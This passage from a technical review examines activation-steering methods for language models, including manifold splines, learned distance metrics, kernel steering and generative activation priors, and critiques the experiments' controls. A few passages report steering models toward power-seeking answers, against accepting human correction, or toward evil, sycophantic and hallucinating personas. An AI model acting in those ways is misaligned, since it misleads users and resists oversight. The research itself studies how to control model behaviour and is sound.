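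Along the curve, probability moved from each answer to its neighbor, whereas along the straight line it often jumped between answers that are not adjacent, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the midpoint of the straight line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single answer. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a short account from Goodfire, the company behind the research, shows this for weekdays, where the straight path leads to predictions that aren't days.

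The flat circle does not explain these jumps, because even the midpoint of the straight path is closer to Tuesday and Wednesday than to any other day. A likely explanation is that the averages do not lie exactly in a plane. Suppose each day also has a component of length r in its own direction, perpendicular to the circle and to the other days' directions. The straight path from Monday to Thursday then mixes Monday's and Thursday's directions but never includes Tuesday's or Wednesday's. If r is greater than 0.55, the midpoint is closer to Monday and Thursday than to the days between them, and a network that picks the nearest day would jump.

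The comparison with the straight line isn't quite fair. Steering along the curve changes 64 coordinates and keeps the rest of the prompt's activation, while the straight-line version replaces the whole activation, which adding a steering vector would not do. This mismatch could account for some of the difference in energy. A straight path within the same 64 dimensions would be a better control.

Before intervening, Wurgaft and colleagues had also checked whether answers that are far apart along the activation curve are far apart along the output curve. The correlation between the two distances was 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the output curve, with correlations from 0.89 for weekdays down to 0.36 for ages.

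The 0.999 is less impressive than it looks because distance along an open curve adds up from one answer to the next. Two curves through the same 91 ages in the same order will therefore agree closely whenever their steps are fairly even in length. They would probably agree as closely if both passed through the ages in the same scrambled order.

### From natural outputs back to activations

If the activation curve matters for behavior, it should also be recoverable from the outputs alone. In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues pick 20 distributions along the output curve, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and search for a path of activations that makes the model produce them. The search starts from the straight line between the two average activations. It uses gradients to reduce the squared Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and the targets, a loss that doesn't include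 the activation curve.

To compare the resulting path with the activation curve, they compute

R² = 1 − Σ (distance to the curve)² / Σ (distance to the path's own mean)²

with both sums taken over the points of the path. A path that lies exactly on the curve scores 1.

| Task | R², recovered path | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
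| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

In every task, matching natural outputs bent the path toward the natural activations. This is better evidence than the energy scores because the path was produced without using the curve. The recovery was only partial, though, and for ages the path scored about halfway between zero and perfect.

Two choices may have helped. The search could change only the first 32 principal components, the directions in which natural activations vary most, which ruled out many unnatural solutions. For months, letters and ages, the researchers also added a small penalty favoring points about as long as the endpoints, to keep the search from taking a shortcut through unusually long activations. On a circle around the origin, this penalty alone would push a straight path outward toward the arc. They did not use it for weekdays, so the 0.77 there is the only one of the four results it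 could not have affected.

The need for a penalty suggests that activations far from the natural ones can also produce natural outputs.

### Three measures of length

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all three paths as shortest paths, or geodesics, under different measures of length. A Riemannian metric G assigns a matrix G(h) to every activation h, and the length of a path π is

L = ∫ √(π̇ᵀ G(π) π̇) dt

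where π̇ is the path's velocity. A step can therefore count as longer in one place, or in one direction, than in another.

The *flat metric* is G = I, the identity matrix. It gives ordinary length, and its shortest paths are straight lines.

The *density metric* makes steps expensive where natural activations are rare:

G(h) = I / (αe^(−E(h)) + β)

Here e^(−E(h)) is large where natural activations are common, and α and β are positive constants. If α = 0.99, β = 0.01, and e^(−E) is 1 on the circle of weekdays and 0 elsewhere, then steps on the circle keep their ordinary length and steps off it count ten times as much. The arc from Monday to Thursday has length 2.69, while the straight line between them has length 19.5, up from 1.95 under the flat metric.

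The *pullback metric* measures a step by how much it changes the output:

G(h) = JᵀgJ + εI

J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation, g measures distance between outputs, and ε is a small constant. Steps that leave the output unchanged are treated as having almost no length.

This last metric does not by itself favor going through Tuesday and Wednesday. If the model is certain of each day, the shortest path from Monday to Thursday in Hellinger distance blends the two directly and has a length of 1.11, while the path through the days between them has a length of 3.33. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by measuring distance only along the curve of natural outputs. In the reverse test, the researchers therefore specify the ordered sequence of answers and look for activations that produce it.

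The experiments used the spline and the search described above and did not solve for shortest paths under the density or pullback metric. *Steering with a learned measure of distance* is a separate line of work. One example, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), learns paths without labels and reports lower energy than the labeled spline.

### Grids and a video model

The same approach works with two coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words over it. With enough of the walk in its context, the model predicts the current word's neighbors on the grid, and its activations form a curved sheet. The researchers fitted a surface to this sheet, using the words' grid positions as coordinates. Moving along one coordinate shifted the predictions vertically and left their horizontal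 position almost unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. Steering in a straight line again made the predictions jump between the endpoints. The results were the same on a 9 × 9 cylinder. Since the words are arbitrary, the model must have built this arrangement from the prompt rather than learned it in training.

They also trained a small recurrent network to predict the next video frame of a car in a valley. Its image encoder places the car's positions along a curve that folds back on itself. When they steered along the curve, the decoded frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they steered along the straight path, the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous.

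The frames from this network are better evidence than the numbers. Distances along the activation and output curves had a correlation of 0.99, but the researchers computed the "output", a list of probabilities, from an activation's distances to points on the activation curve. Much of the agreement therefore results from how the output was defined. The frames come from the network's own decoder, so they are independent evidence that the straight path leaves the region the decoder can handle.

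### Steering an inferred distribution

A mean can vary continuously, unlike the weekdays, which have only seven values. *The Shape of Beliefs* gives Llama 3.2 1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next one roughly match the distribution's mean and standard deviation. As the mean goes from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations trace a curve.

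The researchers then steered the last layer's activations from a mean of 300 toward 700. Adding the difference between the two average activations moved the predicted mean, but by the time it reached 500, the predictions were spread much too widely. Steering along a spline through the averages also moved the mean, but kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. This test is useful because the edit should change the mean without changing the standard deviation.

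They also tried steering with linear probes, each trained for a different mean. Steering in a fixed direction between two probes again widened the predictions. Following a smooth path through the probes' directions kept the spread stable, but only for means between about 300 and 500. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a forum post from May 2026, independently reproduced both steering results. It could not reproduce how well the original paper's probes interpolate between trained values, even with the original code.

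The researchers fitted one spline for the mean and another for the standard deviation, then added the two displacements to predict activations for other combinations of the two. The predictions did not match the real activations, so steering both properties at once would require fitting the whole surface.

In another of their experiments, the numbers in a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The model's own predictions quickly moved toward the new mean but became much wider for a while. The model can therefore produce a wide distribution with an intermediate mean without any intervention. So although the straight path leaves the curve for a standard deviation of 100, it does not necessarily leave the set of all natural activations.

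### What lies between the weekdays

A spline fitted through average activations always includes points between those averages, whether or not the network uses them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the points between the weekday averages and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

They built the weekday curve the same way but steered at the word for the day in layer 2, far from the output. As they moved around the ring at constant speed, the output barely changed near each day and then changed quickly on the way to the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small step along the ring changed later activations 3.7 times as much between days as at the days themselves. The factor was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Steering at layer 28 gave the smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues had seen. Few layers remain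 after it, so a gradual change in the activation leads fairly directly to a gradual change in the output.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for inputs that would naturally fall between two days.

**Time of day.** Points between Monday and Tuesday on the ring do not seem to represent times late on Monday. In sentences such as "It was 7pm on Monday", the time shifted the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighboring days. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict an hour, steering halfway to the next day changed its prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step off the ring, along the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours.

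**Uncertainty.** As prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" became less certain, activations moved toward the center of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days rather than lying between them.

Gupta and colleagues studied activations from tens of thousands of web excerpts that end in a weekday. The activations for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. After they subtracted this shift, seven clusters remained, with few activations between them.

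If uncertain prompts produce activations inside the circle, the straight path isn't wrong merely because it passes closer to the center. Wurgaft and colleagues found supporting evidence in the larger Llama 3.1 70B, where they grouped weekday questions by the number of days to add. Larger numbers made the model less certain, and the groups formed a series of circles along a second dimension. Steering around one of these circles kept the days in order at that level of certainty.

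Other variables may still have continuous curves. Weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous variables such as color to future work. They also caution that researchers do not yet know whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. The means in *The Shape of Beliefs* are a better candidate for a continuous code than weekdays, because lists of numbers can have any mean between 300 and 700.

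Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the same model answers similar questions using ordinary addition rather than calculating with the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 at around layer 18 and then converts 14 to February. They used DAS to find the subspace that holds the sum and copied it from month questions into plain addition problems. In over 60 percent of cases the model then gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month.

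The answers did not reliably form a circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The curve at layer 28 therefore describes how the model represents an answer it has already computed. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer for this reason, and they leave controlling intermediate steps to future work.

### How much the curve can supply

The spline is much less expressive than an invertible network or a hypernetwork. Its shape depends only on the average activations, 7 × 64 = 448 numbers for weekdays, and the researchers fit none of these to the desired outputs. A single coordinate sets the position on the curve and selects the same point for every prompt, so the curve cannot compute an answer from the question. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that fitting curves to natural activations helps exclude the artificial alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues constructed. This seems right for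 maps that depend on activations the network never produces. Between the averages, though, the fit does not provide this protection, because the spline's formula determines the curve there.

A larger concern is that the researchers group activations by the correct answer, so the curve contains a typical activation for each answer. Writing the average for Wednesday into layer 28 makes the model say "Wednesday" regardless of the question, because that activation already contains the answer and the model does no further arithmetic. This is close to copying the answer from another run. It shows that the 64 dimensions contain the answer, but a straight path between neighboring averages would show that too.

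The order of the answers is also a weaker finding than it appears, because a curve that passes through the averages for ages 36, 37 and 38 in that order will produce those ages in that order. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, the labeled spline visited the intermediate ages 95 percent of the time, as one would expect from its construction. If the researchers had drawn the curve through the ages in a scrambled order, the model would probably have produced them in that order too. Whether the curve is open or closed is also an assumption. One could close the curve for ages and steer from 100 directly to 10, although ages are not cyclic.

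Gupta and colleagues also steered the word "Monday" at earlier layers, in questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" If the edit changes Monday to Thursday, the model still has to add two days to reach Saturday. About 70 percent of such edits up to layer 14 led to the correct answer. Because the edit supplies only the starting day, this is much better evidence that the model uses the edited information. However, it supports only the seven averages, not the arcs that join them.

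One could test the arcs between fitted points by fitting the age curve to every second age and checking whether steering to the points in between makes the model produce the missing ages. The control should be a straight line between the same neighbors, since it may work just as well over such short distances.

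## Steering with a learned measure of distance

To fit their splines, Wurgaft and colleagues need the correct answer to every prompt, a choice between a loop and an open line, and, for letters and ages, an order set in advance. Many concepts have no agreed order, or only partly repeat, like a work schedule. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* instead uses the model's outputs to learn a measure of distance, then steers along the shortest path under that measure. The outputs along these paths scored as more natural than with a spline for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages. The scores measure the same kind of distance that the method learned, so a good score is weak evidence about how the network represents weekdays. The paper also lacks a control needed to tell whether the learned distance made any difference.

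### Training an encoder on output distances

The researchers used the same four tasks and the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt they recorded the activation h and the model's probabilities for the possible answers. They then trained an *encoder* φ, a small neural network that turns the 4,096 numbers of an activation into one number per possible answer, which makes seven for weekdays. The main term of the loss, averaged over pairs of prompts, is

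(‖φ(hᵢ) − φ(hⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)²

where dᵢⱼ is the Hellinger distance between the two outputs. Activations that lead to similar outputs therefore get similar encodings, however far apart they are. Training requires a list of possible answers, but no label for any prompt and no order.

The metric for steering is JᵀJ + εI. It has the same form as the pullback metric in the previous section, but J, the *Jacobian*, now contains the derivatives of the encoder's outputs with respect to the activation's coordinates. A small step Δ changes the encoding by about JΔ, and the metric gives this step the length

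√(‖JΔ‖² + ε‖Δ‖²)

For weekdays, J has only seven rows, so at any point there are at least 4,089 independent directions in which a small step leaves the encoding unchanged. Without ε, such steps would have length zero, and a path could include any number of them without its measured length increasing.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the encoder returns the single number h₁² + h₂². Then J = (2h₁, 2h₂), which is (2, 0) at the point (1, 0). With ε = 0.01, a step of 0.1 away from the origin has length 0.2 there, and a step of 0.1 at right angles to it has length 0.01. Now compare three paths from (1, 0) to (0, 1):

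| Path | Encoding along the path | Length, ε = 0 | Length, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | falls from 1 to 0.5, then returns to 1 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Quarter circle | stays at 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Three-quarter circle, the other way around | stays at 1 | 0 | 0.47 |

The metric prefers a curve to the straight line, and ε makes it prefer the direct curve to the detour.

For a real encoder there is no formula for the shortest path. The researchers start with 49 points on the straight line between two activations. They keep the two ends fixed and move the points with a gradient method to reduce the total length of the 50 steps, recomputing J at every point as the path moves. In the example, this would push the middle of the line outward, toward the circle.

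### Results on the four tasks

Each path runs between the average activations for two answers, so choosing its endpoints still requires labels. The table compares the learned metric with a straight line and a spline. Lower energy means more natural outputs. The energies do not appear to be on the same scale as those of Wurgaft and colleagues. The last two columns give the probability of the target answer at the end of the path, which was the same for the straight line and the spline.

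| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, spline | Energy, learned metric | Target, line or spline | Target, learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 5% | 20% |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 13% | 47% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 6% | 7% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 14% | 79% |

With the learned metric, the target was the model's top answer at the end of every path for months and ages, but at the end of only 76 percent of paths for weekdays and 48 percent for letters. The researchers nevertheless conclude that their method reliably reaches the target on every task.

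Target probabilities are higher with the learned metric because the researchers replaced more of the activation. For the learned metric, they replaced all 4,096 numbers. For the straight line and the spline, they changed only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the original activation. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unequal. The metric itself can't explain the higher probabilities, because every path ends at the average activation for the target.

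It also affects the energies. In the weekday experiment, the straight line and the spline hardly steered the model. Its top token was a weekday at only 4 to 5 percent of the points on those paths, compared with 100 percent for the learned metric. The obvious control would be a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions, which the researchers leave to future work.

Wurgaft and colleagues' comparison of the spline with the straight line was unequal. In these experiments both methods used 64 components, and the spline's large advantage disappeared. This is only weak evidence against the spline, because neither method could make the model name a weekday. The spline did move the model through the days in the original experiments, and the reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

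The poor energies for letters and ages may come from the distance itself. If the model is nearly certain of each age, 20 is as far from 30 as from 60 in Hellinger distance, and the training distances contain almost no information about order except among close neighbors. The shortest path can then blend the two end ages directly, as with Monday and Thursday in the previous section. The learned paths visited only 14 percent of the intermediate ages, compared with 63 percent of the intermediate weekdays.

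### Did the learned metric bend the path?

The researchers also trained encoders on the 64 principal components instead of the full activation. They tried 15 versions on weekdays and seven on months. Some learned distances between outputs, others distances between activations, and one per task learned only to reconstruct its input. None of them steered the model. On weekdays, their energies were all between 0.0995 and 0.0997, nearly the same as for the straight line, and the target probability was always 4.9 percent.

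The researchers conclude that the encoder needs both the full activation and training on outputs. However, the versions with 64 components also replaced only 64 components of the model's activation, and their encodings had two numbers instead of seven. Every edit of 64 components gave almost the same result regardless of the path, so the whole difference may come from how much of the activation was replaced.

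In another test on weekdays, the researchers computed the output metric exactly by differentiating through the model's last three layers, which took about three minutes per path instead of 30 seconds. The resulting paths differed from the encoder's by only 0.2 percent of the distance between the endpoints. This suggests that the encoder is a good substitute, though both searches start from the same straight line and would also agree if neither moved far from it. The exact version used ε = 0.001, at which an ordinary distance of 32 counts about as much as the largest possible Hellinger distance, so ε alone could keep a long path fairly straight.

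*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides another reason to expect little bending at layer 28. It also computed the output metric from the model itself, and used it to change the form of a verb, such as "run" to "runs", while disturbing the model's other predictions as little as possible. The control was identical except that it replaced the metric with the identity matrix. At early and middle layers, the control typically disturbed other predictions 1.8 times as much in Llama 3 8B and 2.5 times as much in Qwen3 8B. At the deepest layers tested, including layer 24 of 32 in Llama, the difference was no longer significant.

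### Scoring an encoder on what it learned

Even with the missing control, the energy score would be a circular test. If d is the Hellinger distance between a steered output and the nearest natural one, the energy at that point is

−log(1 − d²)

The encoder learns Hellinger distances between outputs, and the test measures a function of the same distance. The training data also nearly contain labels, because a confident model's probabilities for the seven days reveal its answer. A low energy would therefore show that the encoder had learned its training distances and that the path followed them, but not that the network organizes its activations by those distances, since even a network with random weights has an output metric with its own shortest paths.

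Despite this circularity, the encoder only determines the path. The frozen layers after layer 28 still produce the output at every point along it. As with the spline, the answer at the end of the path comes from the target activation.

Three kinds of test could separate a learned geometry from a learned set of answers:

- Train the encoder without any prompts whose answer is Wednesday, then check whether the path from Tuesday to Thursday passes through Wednesday. The control is a straight line, as in the test suggested for the age curve.
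- Score the path on behavior that played no part in training, such as whether the model says that the day falls on a weekend.
- Assign the output distances to the wrong prompts and train again. If the new paths are just as natural, the learned distances did not matter.

Nobody appears to have published any of these tests for a learned metric. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* holds out a fifth of its weekday prompts, but the full set contains only 49 questions, each worded 21 ways, so the encoder had probably seen most of the held-out questions in other wordings. The researchers used the held-out prompts to decide when to stop training, and the steering tests covered the same seven answers.

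Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, comes closest, using a metric computed from the model instead of a learned one. Picozzi used four prompts to find a change in the activation that made a model prefer true statements or agree less readily with the user, and averaged the output metric over four other prompts to limit side effects. On eight new prompts, the same change had an average effect in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, goal and strength. It also disturbed the model's predictions about three to six times less than a change chosen with the flat metric, but Picozzi measured this disturbance on continuations of the four prompts used to compute the metric. Only the change in behavior was tested on held-out prompts. That result shows that a steering vector can generalize to new prompts, but a vector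 found with the flat metric might do so too. Like Wang and colleagues, Picozzi found that the metric's advantage shrinks toward the output.

### Curveball steering

Learning the geometry from activations alone avoids the circularity. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with the polynomial kernel (x·y + γ)ᵖ, where p is usually 2 or 3. The method has four steps.

1. Collect activations from texts that show a trait and texts that do not. Apply PCA to their kernel features and keep the 20 directions that vary most. This gives a mapping Φ from any activation to 20 coordinates, which it computes by comparing the activation with the training activations.
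2. Average the coordinates for each class, and let z be the vector of length one that points from one average toward the other.
3. For a new activation h, move from Φ(h) to Φ(h) + αz.
4. Return to activation space with an approximate inverse Ψ, which combines training activations:

h ← Ψ(Φ(h) + αz) + (h − Ψ(Φ(h)))

The term in parentheses adds back what the 20 coordinates don't capture, so the activation doesn't change when α = 0. A straight step in the kernel coordinates usually becomes a curved one in activation space, and its direction depends on h. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to map back from kernel coordinates by following a kernel's gradient in activation space.

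The pre-image problem recurs in the return step. With p = 2, the method finds a direction z that separates true from false in the product code, which ordinary steering can't do. But if the method starts at (1, 1), nothing in its inputs distinguishes h₁ from h₂, so it must return a point where the two are equal. The product there cannot be negative, so the method can't change this activation from true to false.

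Raval and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini, on multiple-choice questions about four behaviors. Curveball raised the probability of the intended answer more than linear steering did in seven of eight comparisons. In Llama, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, while linear steering raised it by 16. The largest gap was in Phi, where Curveball raised the probability of accepting correction by humans by 93 points and linear steering raised it by 2. Linear steering changed Phi's probabilities by less than 3 points on all four behaviors. It may have been too weak, since the two methods measure strength in different units. When the models wrote free text in a humorous, rude, excited or sad tone, Curveball did better than linear steering in three comparisons, worse in four and equally well in one.

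These tests aren't circular, because the mapping uses only activations and class labels. But they don't show that curvature explains the gains. Raval and colleagues also steered artificial data on spheres and found that Curveball's advantage grew with curvature. But a more curved sphere is also smaller, so the same linear step overshoots it by more. The return step in that test was also a weighted average of the training points, which keeps the result near the data at any steering strength.

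Their evidence that language model activations are curved has a similar weakness. They trained autoencoders, then divided the length of the shortest path in activation space by the straight-line distance between the encodings. They take a ratio far from 1 as a sign of curvature. But a decoder that multiplied every encoding by 3 would give a ratio of 3 even in a flat space.

Other methods look for curved structure without labels or outputs. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, reduce activations to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a nonlinear method designed to keep neighboring points close together, and treat each dense cluster as a concept manifold. They use these manifolds only to compare layers and models, and report no interventions. Steering with them would require a way to move within a cluster and a way to turn the result back into an activation.

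## Generative models that return edited activations to the natural distribution

Curveball Steering returns to activation space by combining training activations. A more general approach is to train a large generative model on a network's natural activations, then use it to repair edits made by other methods. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, the *Generative Latent Prior* (GLP), on a billion activations. They used it to steer Llama models more strongly at the same level of fluency. Its training involves no target behavior, so it can't learn the desired answers, as a large steering network can. But it can still push activations toward whatever was common in its training data. In a protein model, this correction alone changed a property that researchers were trying to steer.

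### Learning what is typical by removing noise

A *diffusion model* is a network trained to remove random noise that researchers add to examples, such as photographs. To do this well, it has to learn what clean examples usually look like. It can then produce a new example by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

Luo and colleagues use a form of diffusion called *flow matching*. Take a natural activation h, rescaled so that each coordinate has mean zero and variance one over the training data, and a vector ε of standard normal noise. For a noise level t between 0 and 1, mix them:

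z = (1 − t)h + tε

As t rises from 0 to 1, z moves in a straight line from the activation to the noise, with velocity ε − h. The network u receives only z and t, and training minimizes

‖u(z, t) − (ε − h)‖²

Many pairs of activation and noise lead to the same z, so the network cannot recover the exact velocity. As *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) explains, the squared error makes it learn the average velocity over all these pairs. Let ĥ be the average of the natural activations that could have produced z, weighted by their probability. The best prediction is then

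u(z, t) = (z − ĥ)/t

To remove noise, we lower t in small steps of size Δ and move z against the velocity:

z ← z − Δ u(z, t)

Each step moves z a fraction Δ/t of the way toward ĥ, and the network then makes a new prediction. With 20 equal steps, z moves 1/20 of the way toward the first ĥ, then 1/19 of the way toward the new ĥ, and so on until the last step moves it all the way to the latest ĥ.

The loss also measures how typical an activation is, because the network predicts poorly on activations unlike its training data. For comparison, a network that always predicted zero would have an average loss of about 2 per coordinate.

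### Fit and scale

Luo and colleagues trained GLPs on the activations that web text produced in two Llama models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Each GLP is a deep feed-forward network that processes one token's activation at a time. The GLPs for the smaller Llama had 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters, so the largest was bigger than the language model.

To check the fit, they generated activations from pure noise and measured the *Fréchet distance* between these and real activations. This distance depends only on the mean and covariance of each set. For a single coordinate, it is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The distance was 0.55 for a GLP trained on the middle layer of the smaller Llama, and 0.66 on the same layer for a version trained on all 16 layers.

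These numbers are hard to interpret without a reference point. In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) provide one for the GLPs they trained on ESM-2, a language model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. They divide the distance between a prior's samples and real activations by the distance between two samples of real activations. Their best prior had a ratio of 2.42, so its samples were still measurably different from real activations.

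A model can also have a low Fréchet distance without capturing nonlinear structure. The four states of the product code have mean (0, 0), a variance of one in each coordinate and no correlation, like a round Gaussian cloud. A model that generated this cloud would have a distance of zero, although few of its points would lie near the four states. This is a reason to check whether a prior has learned more than a mean and a covariance. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) forecasts a model's activations before it begins to answer. In that work, a Gaussian was a useful baseline, and the benefit of flow matching depended on the model and on the property measured.

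The diffusion loss falls smoothly as training compute C grows. Hinjos and Urcelay fit it with

L = E + A·C^(−a)

where E is the lowest loss that any amount of compute could reach. They found a ≈ 0.056, compared with 0.169 for the original work on language models. Ten times as much compute therefore reduces the part of the loss above E by about 12 percent for the protein model and 32 percent for the language model. They treat their own figure as a description rather than a law, because their experiments covered too small a range of compute to estimate E.

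### Correcting an edit

The correction takes an edited activation partway back to noise and then denoises it:

1. Run the language model up to the chosen layer and make the edit, for example by adding a steering vector.
2. Rescale the edited activation a and mix it with noise at a chosen level t₀, which gives (1 − t₀)a + t₀ε.
3. Use the prior to remove the noise in small steps, from t₀ down to 0, and undo the rescaling.
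4. Put the result back into the language model and continue the run.

The noise level determines how much of the edit survives. Suppose natural activations have a normal distribution in some coordinate, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A perfect prior then turns an edited value a into, on average,

a × σ(1 − t₀) / √((1 − t₀)²σ² + t₀²)

The table gives the share of *a* that remains in a wide coordinate, where natural activations vary a lot, and in a narrow one, where they hardly vary.

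| Noise level t₀ | Wide coordinate, σ = 1 | Narrow coordinate, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 39% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 1% |

Moving the narrow coordinate far from zero takes the activation off the manifold. After correction at a noise level of 0.1, two thirds of this damage remains. At 0.9, the damage is gone, but so is most of the edit in the wide coordinate. A level of around 0.3 to 0.5 works well in this example because the intended edit is in a wide coordinate. If the network stored the variable under test in a narrow coordinate, the correction would remove the intended edit along with the damage.

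The noise also blurs everything else the activation encodes, such as the subject of the sentence. Luo and colleagues suggest that a prior with access to the activation before noise is added could preserve more of this information. Their prior also treats each token separately, so the corrected activation may be typical of some text but not of this token in this sentence.

### Steering strength and fluency

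Strong steering without correction quickly ruins a model's text. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports that when Pythia-2.8B was steered with a difference of means, doubling the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the score for expressing the concept from 0.50 to 0.82, but lowered the combined score for fluency and following instructions from 1.01 to 0.25. At a strength of 4, the combined score was 0.04 while the concept score was still rising, so incoherent text can receive a high concept score.

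To test the correction, Luo and colleagues varied the steering strength and compared how well texts with and without the correction expressed the concept at equal fluency. If they had compared texts at equal strength, a correction could have made the text more fluent merely by shrinking the edit, which gives no advantage when fluency is held equal.

They tested three tasks with the larger Llama. For sentiment, they added a difference of means to make the model's continuations more positive or more negative. For personas, they used existing vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behavior. For the third task, they steered with 500 features from a sparse autoencoder. The correction gave higher concept scores at equal fluency for sentiment and personas. For the autoencoder features, they report that it made the text match the features' descriptions better.

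The table shows the steering strengths used in the published examples for two of the tasks. A strength of 1 means the steering vector is as long as the average activation. The fluency measure for sentiment is the negative log-likelihood of the text, where lower is better, and for features it is a score where higher is better.

| Task | Strength, uncorrected | Strength, corrected | Fluency, uncorrected | Fluency, corrected |
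|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

With the correction, the sentiment edit could be a third stronger without losing fluency. The persona examples are also matched for fluency, though their edit strengths are not listed. The persona test used a GLP trained on base Llama to correct the instruction-tuned version, so a prior trained on one model can be useful for a closely related one.

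The examples also show the limits of the method. Uncorrected sentiment steering made the model repeat that it was a very good student, or write a number with a long string of zeros. The corrected continuations are much more natural, but only one of the three, a book recommendation, is clearly positive. The other two mention a story about a disabled girl and plans for a railway line. In the autoencoder test, one feature represented changes in data or statistics, and the prompt asked for travel advice about Okinawa. The corrected answer discussed temperatures, which fits the feature better than the uncorrected answer about a suspension bridge, but it still gave no advice.

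The correction helped most at strengths of 1 or more, where the steering vector is at least as long as the activation. In this range, priors trained with more compute gave better results on sentiment, measured by the average of the concept and fluency scores. This comparison used only 100 short continuations per prior.

Text quality can also suffer because the steering vector captures more than the target concept. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by taking about 90 percent of their training examples from one group of topics. The steering score of a vector based on class means fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When they projected the vector onto directions in which the target concept varies more than other concepts do, the score on the same skewed data was 0.543. A generative prior might not solve this problem, because text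 about the wrong topic is still natural. They did not include one in their baselines.

### Flows trained on the target behavior

The steering network of Jin and colleagues also moves activations along a learned velocity field. Despite this similarity to GLP, its training is very different. Given a description c of a concept, the network v defines

dh/dt = v(h, t, c)

and moves an unsteered activation from t = 0 to t = T, where T sets the strength. In practice it takes N steps with Euler's method, which treats the velocity as constant during each step:

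h ← h + (T/N) v(h, t, c)

With T = 2 and N = 3, each step has size 2/3. If h = (1, 0) and the velocity there is (0.3, 0.6), the first step moves h to (1.2, 0.4). The network then computes a new velocity at that point. If the velocity were the same everywhere, the method would reduce to adding a steering vector.

GLP's loss compares a predicted velocity with the known difference between noise and a natural activation. Jin and colleagues instead put the final activation into the language model and train on the probability of a text that expresses the concept. A second term in the loss keeps different concepts from producing the same direction. Neither term rewards natural activations directly, so the network can learn any change that makes the desired text more likely.

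On Gemma 2 9B, this method scored 1.113 on new concepts, just above prompting at 1.091. Its advantage was much larger on the 2B model, where two steps were enough to score 0.970 and ten steps did no better than three. The method needed many training concepts to overtake prompting, somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. It also worked better under strong steering than the older methods. On the 9B model, its text stayed fluent at strengths where difference-of-means steering produced very poor text.

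Jin and colleagues found that the paths bend, with early steps pointing in quite different directions from later ones. They take this as a sign that simple assumptions about activation space are incomplete. But the loss depends only on where a path ends, and T was never below 0.5 in training, so an early bend may reflect how this network learned to compute its edit rather than the shape of the language model's activation manifold.

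Other flows carry activations from one class to another. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) trains a flow to transport a source distribution of activations to a target distribution, so that a model reasons more briefly. Training pairs a source activation x₀ with a target activation x₁ and uses the velocity x₁ − x₀. The endpoints should resemble real activations of the target class, unlike those in the method of Jin and colleagues, but they may also bring in other features of that class, as a difference of means does.

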